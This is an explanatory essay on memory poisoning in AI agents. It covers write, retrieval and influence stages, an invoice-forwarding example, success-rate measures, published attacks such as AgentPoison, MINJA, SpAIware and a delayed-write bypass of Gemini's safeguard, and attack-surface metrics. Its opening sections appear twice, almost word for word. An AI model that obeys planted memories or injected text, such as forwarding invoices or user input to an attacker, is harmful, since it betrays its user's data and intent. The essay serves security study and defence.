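# Does more useful persistent memory make AI agents more exploitable?

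## How agent memory works and how it is poisoned

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. An agent here means a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that a developer has connected to tools so that it can also read email, search the web or edit files. Memory makes agents more helpful because the user doesn't have to explain the same project every morning, and the agent can repeat what worked last time. Attackers can also target this memory. Memory poisoning means getting harmful or false content into an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later behaviour, possibly weeks after the attacker last had contact with the agent.

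Text that an agent with persistent memory processed last month can change what it does today, which makes the memory both useful and exploitable. Whether the agent can have the benefit without the weakness depends on how content gets into memory, how the agent retrieves it and what the agent then does with it.

### Why a model forgets, and what a memory system adds

A language model stores its lasting knowledge in its parameters, numbers that are set in training and don't change during ordinary use. The context window holds everything specific to a conversation, as text that the model processes when it produces a reply. The model doesn't retain that text after the session ends, so the next session starts with the same parameters and an empty window. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, treat memory as what turns a static model into an agent that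 adapts, because nobody can update the parameters quickly enough to achieve this.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bigger context window improves recall within a session but carries nothing over to the next one. A developer could paste every past conversation into each new window, but the pasted archive would then be a crude memory system.

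A memory system has a store (S), a write function (W) and a retrieval function (R). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the poisoning benchmark MPBench, writes these as a triple (S, W, R). W turns whatever is in the context window into an update to the store. R takes a query, usually the user's new request, and returns some subset of the stored entries. In a typical session, R fetches some entries, the software places them in the window next to the user's request, the model does the task, and W saves something about what happened. Hu and colleagues add a maintenance step in which the system merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and throws away entries of little use.

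The write step is where systems differ most in ways that matter for security. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels:

- An explicit instruction in the window to remember something, which the agent carries out as given.
- A standing policy in the developer's instructions, such as "save relevant information", which the model applies to whatever content comes in.
- Compaction, where the system summarises a long history because the window is full or the session is ending.
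- The conversion of a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Only the explicit instruction specifies in advance what is stored. In the other cases the model chooses what to store, so an attacker can poison the memory with content that merely looks worth keeping.

### What agents store, and in what form

Dash and colleagues sort long-term memory by its content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world ("invoices go out on Fridays"). Experience memory holds records of past attempts and their outcomes ("the upload failed until the file was a PDF"). Procedural memory holds instructions the agent can load and follow, such as the steps of the month-end billing run. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target because a false procedure directly governs the agent's actions, while a false fact only informs its reasoning.

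Any of this content can sit in several kinds of store:

- Raw history. The system keeps transcripts and searches them or pastes them back in. It loses very little, and that includes anything an attacker put there.
- Document-style retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same to the query and returns the *k* closest passages.
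- Extracted facts. A model goes over the session and writes down short statements, discarding the rest. The open-source system Mem0 works like this.
- Linked notes. The system writes a note about each session, connects it to related notes and can revise old notes as new ones arrive, as in A-MEM.
- Graphs. The system stores people, companies and things as nodes and the relations between them as edges, and a search returns relations. Graphiti is an example.
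- Editable lists. The assistant keeps a short list of saved facts that the user can open, correct and delete. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot both have one.

Real systems mix these. Letta, for instance, loads a small core memory into every session and keeps a larger archive to search when needed.

These choices determine how hard an attacker has to work at each stage. Extraction can lose a poisoned sentence by accident, just as it loses useful detail. If a system includes a short list of memories in every conversation, the attacker doesn't have to guess what the user will ask to get a poisoned entry retrieved. Maintenance can help or hinder an attack. Lin and colleagues note that when a system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may get higher retrieval priority and look more authoritative than the entry did. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026)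 tested the same kinds of attack on five memory systems and found all five susceptible, to very different degrees.

The line between document retrieval and memory is blurry, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Their working distinction is that classical RAG searches text that somebody else maintains, while agent memory grows out of the agent's own activity. This matters to an attacker, who has to get a document into a collection to poison it but can poison a memory by putting content where the agent will come across it and save it.

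### Prompt injection

Memory poisoning builds on prompt injection, an older attack in which someone gives a language model text that makes it depart from what its developer or user asked for. In the early cases, the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect version, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document and waits for somebody else's assistant to process it.

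This works because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the web page and the retrieved memories as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Labels can mark each part, but nothing strictly prevents the model from treating a sentence in the web page as an order. Dash and colleagues list a related failure, in which a model can't reliably tell which of several sources in the same context window a piece of content came from.

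Greshake and colleagues also gave the first demonstration of an injection that outlived its session. They built a chat application on GPT-4 with a simple key-value store as long-term memory. In one session, an injected prompt led the model to save part of the attack to the store. They then reset the agent, and it behaved normally. When the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, the model retrieved the saved text and the injection took effect again. The payload was harmless (the assistant talked like a pirate), and they staged only one example and reported no success rate. The attack also required the user to ask for the memory, whereas many later systems fetch memories unprompted.

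Memory poisoning differs from ordinary injection in that it targets "what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards", according to David Kasabji, a threat-intelligence specialist at the security firm Conscia, quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

### One email about invoices

Yang and colleagues use a business email as their example, and it's worth following through slowly.

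On a Monday, the user asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. One message, which looks like a routine email from a supplier, falsely says that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. This passage enters the context window along with the user's actual request. The agent might act on it immediately and leak an invoice, but without memory the damage would end there.

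If the agent has memory, a write function runs when the session ends and extracts lasting facts about the user. A stranger's claim that the user wants copies of invoices sent to a particular address has the same form as such a fact, so the function saves it as a short note. The note doesn't record where the claim came from, and its format is the same as that of entries for things the user really said.

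For the next three weeks, the user asks about travel and meeting notes, so the retrieval function does not return the note about invoices. By then, the original email has long been out of the context window and may have been deleted.

Eventually the user asks the agent to bill a customer. The request resembles the note, so retrieval returns it, probably alongside genuine notes about payment terms. The agent handles the note like any other stored preference and sends the invoice to the customer with a copy to the attacker, who has done nothing since the original email. Lin and colleagues observe that a detector limited to one session at a time can't examine both the start and the end of such an attack.

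The write function runs again after the billing session and may record that the agent sent a copy to that address. Yang and colleagues call this propagation. Because new entries now also carry the poison, deleting the original note may not be enough. They suggest that several matching entries can make the instruction look like established practice.

The attack could also have failed at any point. The write function might not have saved the passage, the search might have ranked other notes higher, or the model might have retrieved the note and not acted on it.

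### How to count a success

Since the attack has to get through each stage in turn, its chance of success in a given later session is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

Take some invented numbers. Suppose an attacker sends the invoice email to 100 users, and 60 of the agents write a poisoned note. In the next billing session, retrieval returns the note for half of those, which is 30. The agent acts on it in 40% of those cases, which is 12. So:

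0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12

End-to-end success, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a later session counted from the first exposure, is 12%. The same experiment can also legitimately be summarised by three other rates. The write rate, the share of attacks that leave poisoned content in memory, is 60%. The retrieval rate, the share of later sessions in which poisoned content comes back to the model, is 30%, counting users whose agents never stored anything. The influence rate, the share of successfully written poisons that change later behaviour, is 20% (12 of 60). Papers have published all of these under names like "attack success rate", so Lin and colleagues warn against reading a conditional activation rate as an end-to-end one.

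A stored note can cause harm in every session where it is relevant. Suppose each user sends ten invoices in separate sessions, and the sessions are independent once the note is stored. If each session has a 20% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Multiplying by the 60% of agents that stored the note gives about 54%. This is run-level reach, the share of multi-session runs in which the attack succeeds at least once after the poisoning. Real sessions aren't independent, because the same model reads the same note each time, and a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again. The true figure would therefore be lower than 54%, but it could still be well above the 12% for a single session.

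### From poisoned documents to planted recommendations

Early research assumed that the attacker could write to the store and studied the later stages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add a few texts to a document collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia, and who wants one chosen question to get one chosen wrong answer. It shows that the retriever must return each poisoned text for that question, and that the model must give the attacker's answer when it has the text as context. These two conditions are the last two factors in the product above. With five poisoned texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions on one standard dataset, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever or the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*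 (2025) finds that the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Five poisoned texts are likely to be a majority if the retriever returns only a handful, but an attacker who can place only one is much less likely to succeed.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, extended the idea to agents' long-term memory. They inserted a few malicious worked examples into the stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, and tied them to a trigger phrase. They optimised the phrase so that any request containing it would map to a separate region of the embedding space, close to the poisoned entries. Fewer than 0.1% of the entries were malicious, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, a figure that has been widely repeated. In the body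 of the paper, however, 82% is the rate of successful retrieval, and end-to-end success was 63%. The researchers also wrote the malicious entries into memory themselves, and the attack requires the victim's request to contain the trigger phrase.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that needs neither assumption. The attacker only asks questions and reads the answers, as any ordinary user can. The agents studied save their own past reasoning as examples for later tasks. The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to replace one entity with another in its reasoning, and gradually removes the prompting until the saved record looks like a normal query with a bad answer. When another user later asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and copies the pattern. In the medical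 case, a request about one patient's prescription leads to another patient's data. Across a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, attempts to write malicious records to memory succeeded 98.2% of the time on average, and the attack produced the malicious reasoning 76.8% of the time.

These numbers are high, but they depend on all users sharing one memory store. Dong and colleagues argue that shared stores are common, and that an attacker could get around separate stores by hijacking an account. Hijacking an account seems to me a different attack with its own difficulties.

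## How agent memory works and how it is poisoned

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. An agent here means a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it read email, search the web or edit files. Memory makes agents more helpful because the user doesn't have to explain the same project again, and the agent can repeat what worked last time. Attackers can exploit this memory by poisoning it, which means getting harmful or false content into it so that it affects the agent's later behaviour, possibly weeks after the attacker last had any contact with the agent.

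Persistent memory is both useful and exploitable because text the agent processed last month can change what it does today. Whether an agent can have the benefit without the weakness depends on how content gets into memory, how it is retrieved and what the agent then does with it.

### Why a model forgets, and what a memory system adds

A language model's lasting knowledge is stored in its parameters, numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Information specific to a conversation is held in the context window, the text the model processes when it produces a reply. The next session starts with the same parameters and an empty window. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats memory as what turns a static model into an agent that adapts, because the parameters can't be updated quickly enough to do so.

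Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context window improves recall within a session but carries nothing over to the next one. A developer could paste every past conversation into each new window, but that archive would then be a crude memory system.

A memory system has a store, a write function and a retrieval function. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the poisoning benchmark MPBench, writes these as a triple (S, W, R). W turns whatever is in the context window into an update to the store. R takes a query, usually the user's new request, and returns some of the stored entries. In a typical session, R fetches some entries, the software places them in the window next to the user's request, the model does the task, and W saves something about what happened. Hu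 and colleagues add a maintenance step in which the system merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries of little use.

Content can reach the store by several routes. Dash and colleagues distinguish four:

- An explicit instruction in the window to remember something, which the agent carries out as given.
- A standing policy in the developer's instructions, such as saving whatever seems relevant, which the model applies to incoming content.
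- Compaction, where the system summarises a long history because the window is full or the session is ending.
- The conversion of a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Only the explicit instruction specifies in advance what will be stored. On the other routes, the model selects what to store, so an attacker can succeed with content that merely looks worth keeping.

### What agents store, and in what form

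Dash and colleagues sort long-term memory into three types by content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world ("invoices go out on Fridays"). Experience memory holds records of past attempts and their outcomes ("the upload failed until the file was a PDF"). Procedural memory holds instructions the agent can load and follow, such as the steps of the month-end billing run. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target because a false procedure directly governs the agent's actions, while a false fact only informs its reasoning.

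Any of this content can sit in several kinds of store:

- Raw history. The system keeps transcripts and searches them or pastes them back in. It loses very little, and that includes anything an attacker put there.
- Document-style retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same to the query and returns the *k* closest passages.
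- Extracted facts. A model goes over the session and writes down short statements, discarding the rest. The open-source system Mem0 works like this.
- Linked notes. The system writes notes about each session, connects them to related notes and can revise old ones as new ones arrive, as in A-MEM.
- Graphs. The system stores people, companies and things as nodes and the relations between them as edges, and a search returns relations. Graphiti is an example.
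- Editable lists. The assistant keeps a list of saved facts that the user can open and prune. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot both have one.

Real systems mix these. Letta, for instance, has a hierarchy in which a core memory supplies the same context to session after session.

These choices determine how hard an attacker has to work at each stage. Extraction can lose a poisoned sentence by accident, just as it loses useful detail. If the system adds a short list of memories to every conversation, an attacker who gets an entry onto that list doesn't have to guess what the user will ask. Maintenance can help or hinder the attacker. Lin and colleagues note that when a system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may get higher retrieval priority and look more authoritative than the entry did. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares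 five memory systems, found all five susceptible, but to very different degrees.

The line between document retrieval and memory is blurry, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Historically, RAG searched text that somebody else maintained, while agent memory grows out of the agent's own activity. An attacker therefore has to get a document into a collection to poison it, but can poison an agent's memory by putting content where the agent will come across it and save it.

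### Prompt injection

Memory poisoning builds on prompt injection, an older attack in which someone gives a language model text that makes it depart from what its developer or user asked for. In early cases, the attacker typed that text to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document and waits for someone else's assistant to process it.

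This works because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the web page and the retrieved memories as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it operates on). Labels can mark each part, but no hard boundary stops the model from treating a sentence in the web page as an instruction. Dash and colleagues list a related failure, in which a model can't reliably determine which of several sources in its context window a piece of content came from.

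Greshake and colleagues also gave an early demonstration of an injection that persisted across sessions. They built a chat application on GPT-4 with a simple key-value store as long-term memory. In one session, an injected prompt led the model to save part of the attack to the store. After a reset, the agent behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. The model then retrieved the saved text and was compromised again. This was one staged example with no reported success rate, and the payload was harmless (the assistant talked like a pirate). The user also had to ask for the memory, whereas many later systems retrieve memories automatically.

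In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, told O'Flaherty (2026) that memory poisoning differs from ordinary injection because it targets "what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

### One email about invoices

Yang and colleagues use a business email as their example, and it's worth following slowly, with some invented detail.

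On a Monday, the user asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. One message looks like routine correspondence from a supplier, but a passage in it falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. That passage is now in the context window along with the user's request. The agent might act on it immediately and leak an invoice, but without memory the damage would end there.

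If the agent has memory, the write function runs when the session ends. It picks out durable facts about the user, and the passage is phrased as one. The function saves a short note that the user wants copies of invoices sent to that address. The note doesn't include where the claim came from, so a stranger's assertion about the user now has the same format as things the user really said.

The note about invoices has no effect for the next three weeks, because the user asks about travel and meeting notes and the retrieval function does not return it for those queries. By then the original email is no longer in the context window, and the user may have deleted it.

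Later, the user asks the agent to bill a customer. Because the request resembles the planted note, the agent's memory system retrieves the note, probably along with genuine ones about payment terms. The agent sends the invoice to the customer and a copy to the attacker, who has done nothing since the original email. In the logs, the agent appears to be following an ordinary user preference. Lin and colleagues observe that a detector that examines one turn at a time can't connect the storing of the note to the action it later causes.

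The write function runs again after the billing session and may record that the agent sent a copy to that address. Yang and colleagues call this spread of the poison to new entries propagation. Because of it, deleting the original note may not be enough. They suggest that several matching entries can make the instruction look like established practice.

The attack could also have failed at any step. The write function might not have saved the passage, the search might have returned other notes instead, or the model might have received the note and not acted on it.

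### How to count a success

Since the attack has to get through each stage in turn, its chance of success in a given later session is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

Take some invented numbers. Suppose an attacker sends the invoice email to 100 users, and 60 of the agents write a poisoned note. In the next billing session, retrieval returns the note for half of those, which is 30. The agent acts on it in 40% of those cases, which is 12. So:

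0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12

End-to-end success, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a later session counted from the first exposure, is 12%. Other valid measures of the same experiment give very different figures. The write rate, the share of attacks that leave poisoned content in memory, is 60%. The retrieval rate, the share of later sessions in which poisoned content returns to the model, is 30%, including sessions for users whose agents never stored anything. The influence rate, the share of successfully written poisons that change later behaviour, is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

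Papers use "attack success rate" for different measurements. In MPBench it is a write rate, while in MemoryDojo it measures success in the session where the poison first appears. Lin and colleagues warn against reading a conditional activation rate as an end-to-end rate.

A stored note can cause harm in every later session where it is relevant, so the risk accumulates. Suppose each user sends ten invoices and, generously to the attacker, that the sessions are independent once the note is stored. Each session has a 20% chance of a leak, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Since only 60% of agents stored the note, the run-level reach is about 54%. This is the share of multi-session runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved at least once after the poisoning. Real sessions aren't independent, because a model that ignored the note once will probably ignore it again.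 The true figure would therefore be lower than 54%, but it could still be well above the single-session figure of 12%.

### From poisoned documents to planted recommendations

Early research studied attacks on the later stages and assumed that the write would succeed. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could add a few texts to a document collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia, and wanted the model to give a specific wrong answer to a specific question. The retriever must return each text for that question, and the model must give the attacker's answer when it has the text as context. These two conditions are the last two factors in the product above. With five poisoned texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions on one standard dataset, even though the attacker had no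 access to the retriever or the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Placing five per question makes this much more likely if the retriever returns only a handful of texts, but an attacker who can place only one is much less likely to succeed.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, applied the idea to agents and their long-term memory. They inserted a few malicious worked examples into the stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, and tied them to a trigger phrase. They optimised the phrase so that any request containing it would land close to the poisoned entries in the embedding space and far from everything else. Fewer than 0.1% of the entries were malicious, and performance on ordinary requests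 fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which Lin and colleagues repeat in their survey, but the introduction reports 82% for successful retrieval and 63% for end-to-end success. The researchers measured the 63% after writing the malicious entries to memory themselves, and the attack works only if the victim's request contains the trigger phrase.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. Its attack, MINJA, requires only what an ordinary user can do: ask questions and read the answers. The target agents save their own past reasoning as examples for later tasks. The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to substitute one entity for another in its reasoning, and gradually removes the prompting until the saved record looks like a normal query with a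 bad answer. When another user later asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and copies the pattern. For example, a request to a health-records agent about one patient's prescription leads to another patient's data. Across a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, attempts to write malicious records to memory succeeded 98.2% of the time on average, and the attack produced the malicious reasoning 76.8% of the time.

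Those high numbers depend on all users sharing one memory store. Dong and colleagues argue that shared stores are common, and that an attacker could get around separate stores by hijacking an account. But hijacking an account is a separate attack with its own difficulties, and the figures don't apply to a personal assistant whose store has one user.

The first evidence for personal assistants came from demonstrations. In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the ticket, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a fuller attack that he reported in June. An untrusted page planted instructions in memory that made the macOS app send everything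 the user typed, and every reply, to the attacker's server, even in new conversations. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024 that blocked the channel used to send the data out, but websites could still write to memory.

Google tried to protect Gemini's memory by generally preventing the model from calling sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while it was processing untrusted data. In late 2024, Rehberger got around this with a document that delayed the write until the user's next ordinary reply, when it looked like the user's own request. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* records that Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The interface did show the user that a memory had been saved. The following May, Google DeepMind (2025) described a programme of automated attacks on its own models, which it credited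 with significantly improving Gemini's resistance to indirect injection. In January 2026, the security firm Radware disclosed an attack on ChatGPT in which instructions from a shared file entered memory and ran before every answer (*ZombieAgent*). These sources all establish that an attack was possible on a real product at a certain date, but none gives a rate for such attacks.

The first sign that memory poisoning was in routine use came from marketing departments. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported about 50 distinct prompts with which 31 companies had tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. Its researchers found them by reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. Typically the prompt sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking the button opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember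 the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, and freely available tools made such buttons easy to add. The count includes attempts whether or not they changed an assistant's memory. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between platforms and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot.

### Three things "unavoidable" could mean

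People who call this weakness unavoidable can mean quite different things. The five invented memory designs below help separate these meanings. Each is scored on usefulness (what memory adds for the user, measured here as accurate recall) and on end-to-end attack success.

| Design | Accurate recall | End-to-end attack success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% |
| B | 65% | 20% |
| C | 75% | 35% |
| D | 75% | 10% |
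| E | 85% | 30% |

Design D has the same recall as C and lets through far fewer attacks. It also has higher recall than B and lets through fewer attacks, so D is a better choice than B or C for anyone who cares only about these two measures. Among A, D and E, switching to a design with higher recall also lets more attacks through. These three designs form the Pareto frontier, which means that for each of them, no tested alternative is at least as good on both usefulness and security and better on one.

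The weakest claim is that usefulness and exploitability tend to rise together. They do in the table, with a correlation of about 0.7, but that could be because the teams that worked hardest on recall haven't yet worked on security.

A stronger claim is that usefulness and security trade off among the best designs, as they do along A, D and E. This is the version that matters to somebody choosing a system today, but it holds only relative to the designs people have built and tested. If a sixth design, F, had 85% recall and 5% attack success, it would be the only design on the frontier, and the trade-off would disappear. The correlation across all six designs would still be about 0.3, so a researcher could truthfully report that more useful systems tend to be more exploitable, even though the best available system would not require giving up either usefulness or security.

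The strongest claim is that memory logically cannot be useful without being exploitable. Experiments can't prove this because it covers designs that nobody has built, so a proof would have to argue from what useful memory is. Experiments can't easily refute it either, since a system that withstood every tested attack might fall to the next one. Even if the claim is true, making memory more useful may not make it more exploitable. Perhaps any memory that learns from outside content must be exploitable to some degree, but that degree could be a fixed 1% whether recall is 50% or 95%.

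## The case that useful memory must be exploitable

Memory is useful when something the agent processed in one session improves what it does in another. For that to happen, outside content has to enter memory, and memory has to influence what the agent does. An attacker needs the same two things, so people who think the weakness is unavoidable argue that developers can't block the attacker without also preventing the agent from learning.

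### Learning and poisoning share a path

In several recent attacks, the attacker never writes to the memory store directly. *MemoryGraft* (2025) assumes an attacker who can only supply documents for the agent to process, and can't alter existing records or intercept queries. The documents contain plausible records of supposedly successful tasks. The agent saves these records as experience during its normal write step, and when a similar task comes up, it copies the recorded procedure without checking whether it is correct or where it came from. By repeating the process, the attacker can make malicious records a larger share of those the agent retrieves for that kind of task.

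*SkillJack* (2026) studies poisoning in agents that distil their experience into reusable skills. The attacker can't modify the skill library or the code that extracts skills, but can get a poisoned record into the material the agent learns from. Once the agent's software accepts the record and extracts a skill from it, the attacker's influence is stored in a separate file, and deleting the original record may no longer remove it.

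The clearest example is *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), which targets SED, a defence that observes attacks and writes policies to stop them. The attacker exposes SED to a genuinely harmful episode, and SED writes and stores a policy in response. The policy may continue to block the original attack but also persistently interfere with legitimate work. A filter for false content would not catch this, because the attacker uses "the defense's normal learning path" and plants no false record.

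*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes an attacker's ability to write to memory as "the ordinary consequence" of an agent browsing the web, calling tools or sharing a store with other agents. The attacker in its threat model can add memories but cannot read private ones, change existing ones or raise the trust level of new ones. The paper still assumes that poisoned memories will get in, and measures how useful the memory remains afterwards.

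This is a strong argument against any agent that saves what strangers tell it and later acts on it as if the user had said it. It is weaker as an argument that more useful memory is more exploitable. Spam and wanted email arrive by the same path, yet filters keep most spam out of inboxes. An agent can also become more useful without taking in more from strangers, for instance by getting better at recalling what its own user told it. Showing that exploitability grows with usefulness would require measuring how exposed each system is.

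### Measuring the attack surface

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) treats each part of an agent as an interface where "capability expansion creates attack surface growth". The attack surface is the parts of a system through which an attacker can put data in, get data out or change behaviour. Long-term memory adds to it because an attacker might plant records or extract private ones.

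But Wibowo and Polyzos also describe an attack on agents that remember too little. The attacker keeps up a harmless conversation until the safety instructions no longer fit in the context window, and then makes the malicious request. They propose pinning those instructions in the window, so here better memory makes an agent safer. For long-term memory, they recommend controlling access and checking what goes in and comes out, rather than doing without it.

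The idea of an attack surface comes from ordinary software. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, advised installing only the features of a product that are needed, because this leaves less code open to attack. The same year, Howard, Pincus and Wing turned the idea into a relative measure in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. A count of known bugs misses the undiscovered ones, so they counted opportunities for attack instead, along three dimensions:

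- Targets and enablers: the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or can use along the way.
- Channels and protocols: the routes by which the attacker reaches them, and the rules for communicating over those routes.
- Access rights: who may do what to each program, file or channel.

For Windows, Howard and colleagues listed 20 kinds of opportunity for attack, gave each instance a weight, and added up the weights to get a score. An open network socket counted 1.0. A service counted 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and another 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. They warn against reading much into the total, since it adds up unlike things, and against comparing systems that face different threats, such as Windows and Linux.

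Some of their results fit the view that capability and exposure go together. Microsoft's security checklists told administrators to disable services, remove unnecessary accounts and tighten permissions. Following them lowered the score from 598.3 to 395.4 for Windows NT 4.0 with its web server, and from 342.2 to 305.1 for Windows 2000. Part of that improvement came from giving up features. Howard and colleagues note that a system whose features are off by default can become just as insecure once its owner turns them on.

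In another of their comparisons, however, enabling the web server raised the attack surface score of NT 4.0 dramatically but that of the newer Windows Server 2003 only marginally. Much the same capability can therefore add different amounts of exposure, depending on the system.

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, developed the measure further. They count the methods (functions), channels and persistent data items that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out. Each one contributes its damage potential, d, divided by the effort, e, that an attacker must make to use it. The result is three separate totals:

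Attack surface = ( Σ d/e over methods, Σ d/e over channels, Σ d/e over persistent data items )

An attacker's effort depends on the access rights they need. Something anyone can reach contributes more than something equally dangerous that only an administrator can reach.

An agent's memory is a persistent data item, so the metric extends to it naturally. In an example with invented scores, an email assistant without memory has functions for reading and sending mail that contribute 4, and its only channel, the inbox, contributes 2. Its only persistent data item is a settings file, which contributes 1 because its damage potential and effort are both 4.

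Now the developer adds memory. The save and retrieve functions add 1 each to the methods total. The store has damage potential 8, because its contents affect what the assistant sends and to whom. The effort to attack it is only 1, because anyone who can email the user can get a note saved. The store adds 8/1 = 8 to the data total.

Finally, the developer changes the permissions so that the store accepts only what the user enters. An attacker now has to take over the user's account, which raises the effort to 8, and the store's contribution falls to 8/8 = 1.

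| Version of the assistant | Methods | Channels | Persistent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Memory that can save from anyone's email | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| The same memory, but only the user may write | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Adding memory enlarged the attack surface, as Wibowo and Polyzos would expect. But most of the increase came from the choice of who could write to the memory store, and the developer reversed that part without removing any functionality.

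The restricted memory may still be less useful. The assistant runs the same functions, but it can no longer learn from a supplier's email that the supplier has moved office. The metric can show that one design is less exposed than another, but it doesn't measure this loss to the user, so judging whether the design is still worth having requires a separate measurement.

### What recent counts for agents add

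Recent lists of AI agents' attack surfaces differ in length. Wibowo and Polyzos divide a single agent into five components. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) labels eight entry points. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of research on agents with tools, lists ten attack surfaces, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and other agents with bodies, lists twelve. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines the interfaces of one framework, including its plugin distribution, tool interface and the channel between cooperating agents.

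Most of this disagreement is about how to divide up the attack surface, so a longer list doesn't mean a more exposed agent. The twelve surfaces for embodied agents count context, memory and retrieval as one, while Dash and colleagues find four write channels and nine structural vulnerabilities in memory poisoning alone.

Paper counts are also a poor guide to risk, because they reflect what researchers have chosen to study. In the embodied survey, only 2 of the 58 attack records involve context or memory, while 29 involve cameras and other sensors. In the survey with eight entry points, 17 of the 74 attack papers use retrieved documents and 5 use messages between agents.

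Dehghantanha and Homayoun's entry for memory is more informative because it lists what an attack typically requires, which is only that the memory be writable. Any memory that stores new information meets this condition, but the assistant in the table shows that who can write to it matters a great deal.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that as developers add tools, memory, credentials and channels to other agents, the attack surface grows with the product of these additions, not their sum. This could be true because content from any source might reach any tool. An agent with three sources of outside content and four tools has 12 possible routes from a source to a tool, and a fourth source would add four more. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that adding up their weights leaves out interactions of this kind.

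Memory also adds routes between sessions. Suppose an agent browses the web on Mondays with no access to payments, and makes payments on Fridays with no access to the web. A web page can influence a payment only through memory, by getting the agent to save a note on Monday that it retrieves on Friday. Memory therefore creates a path from untrusted input to a privileged action. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring the shortest such path, where a longer path means more barriers for the attacker.

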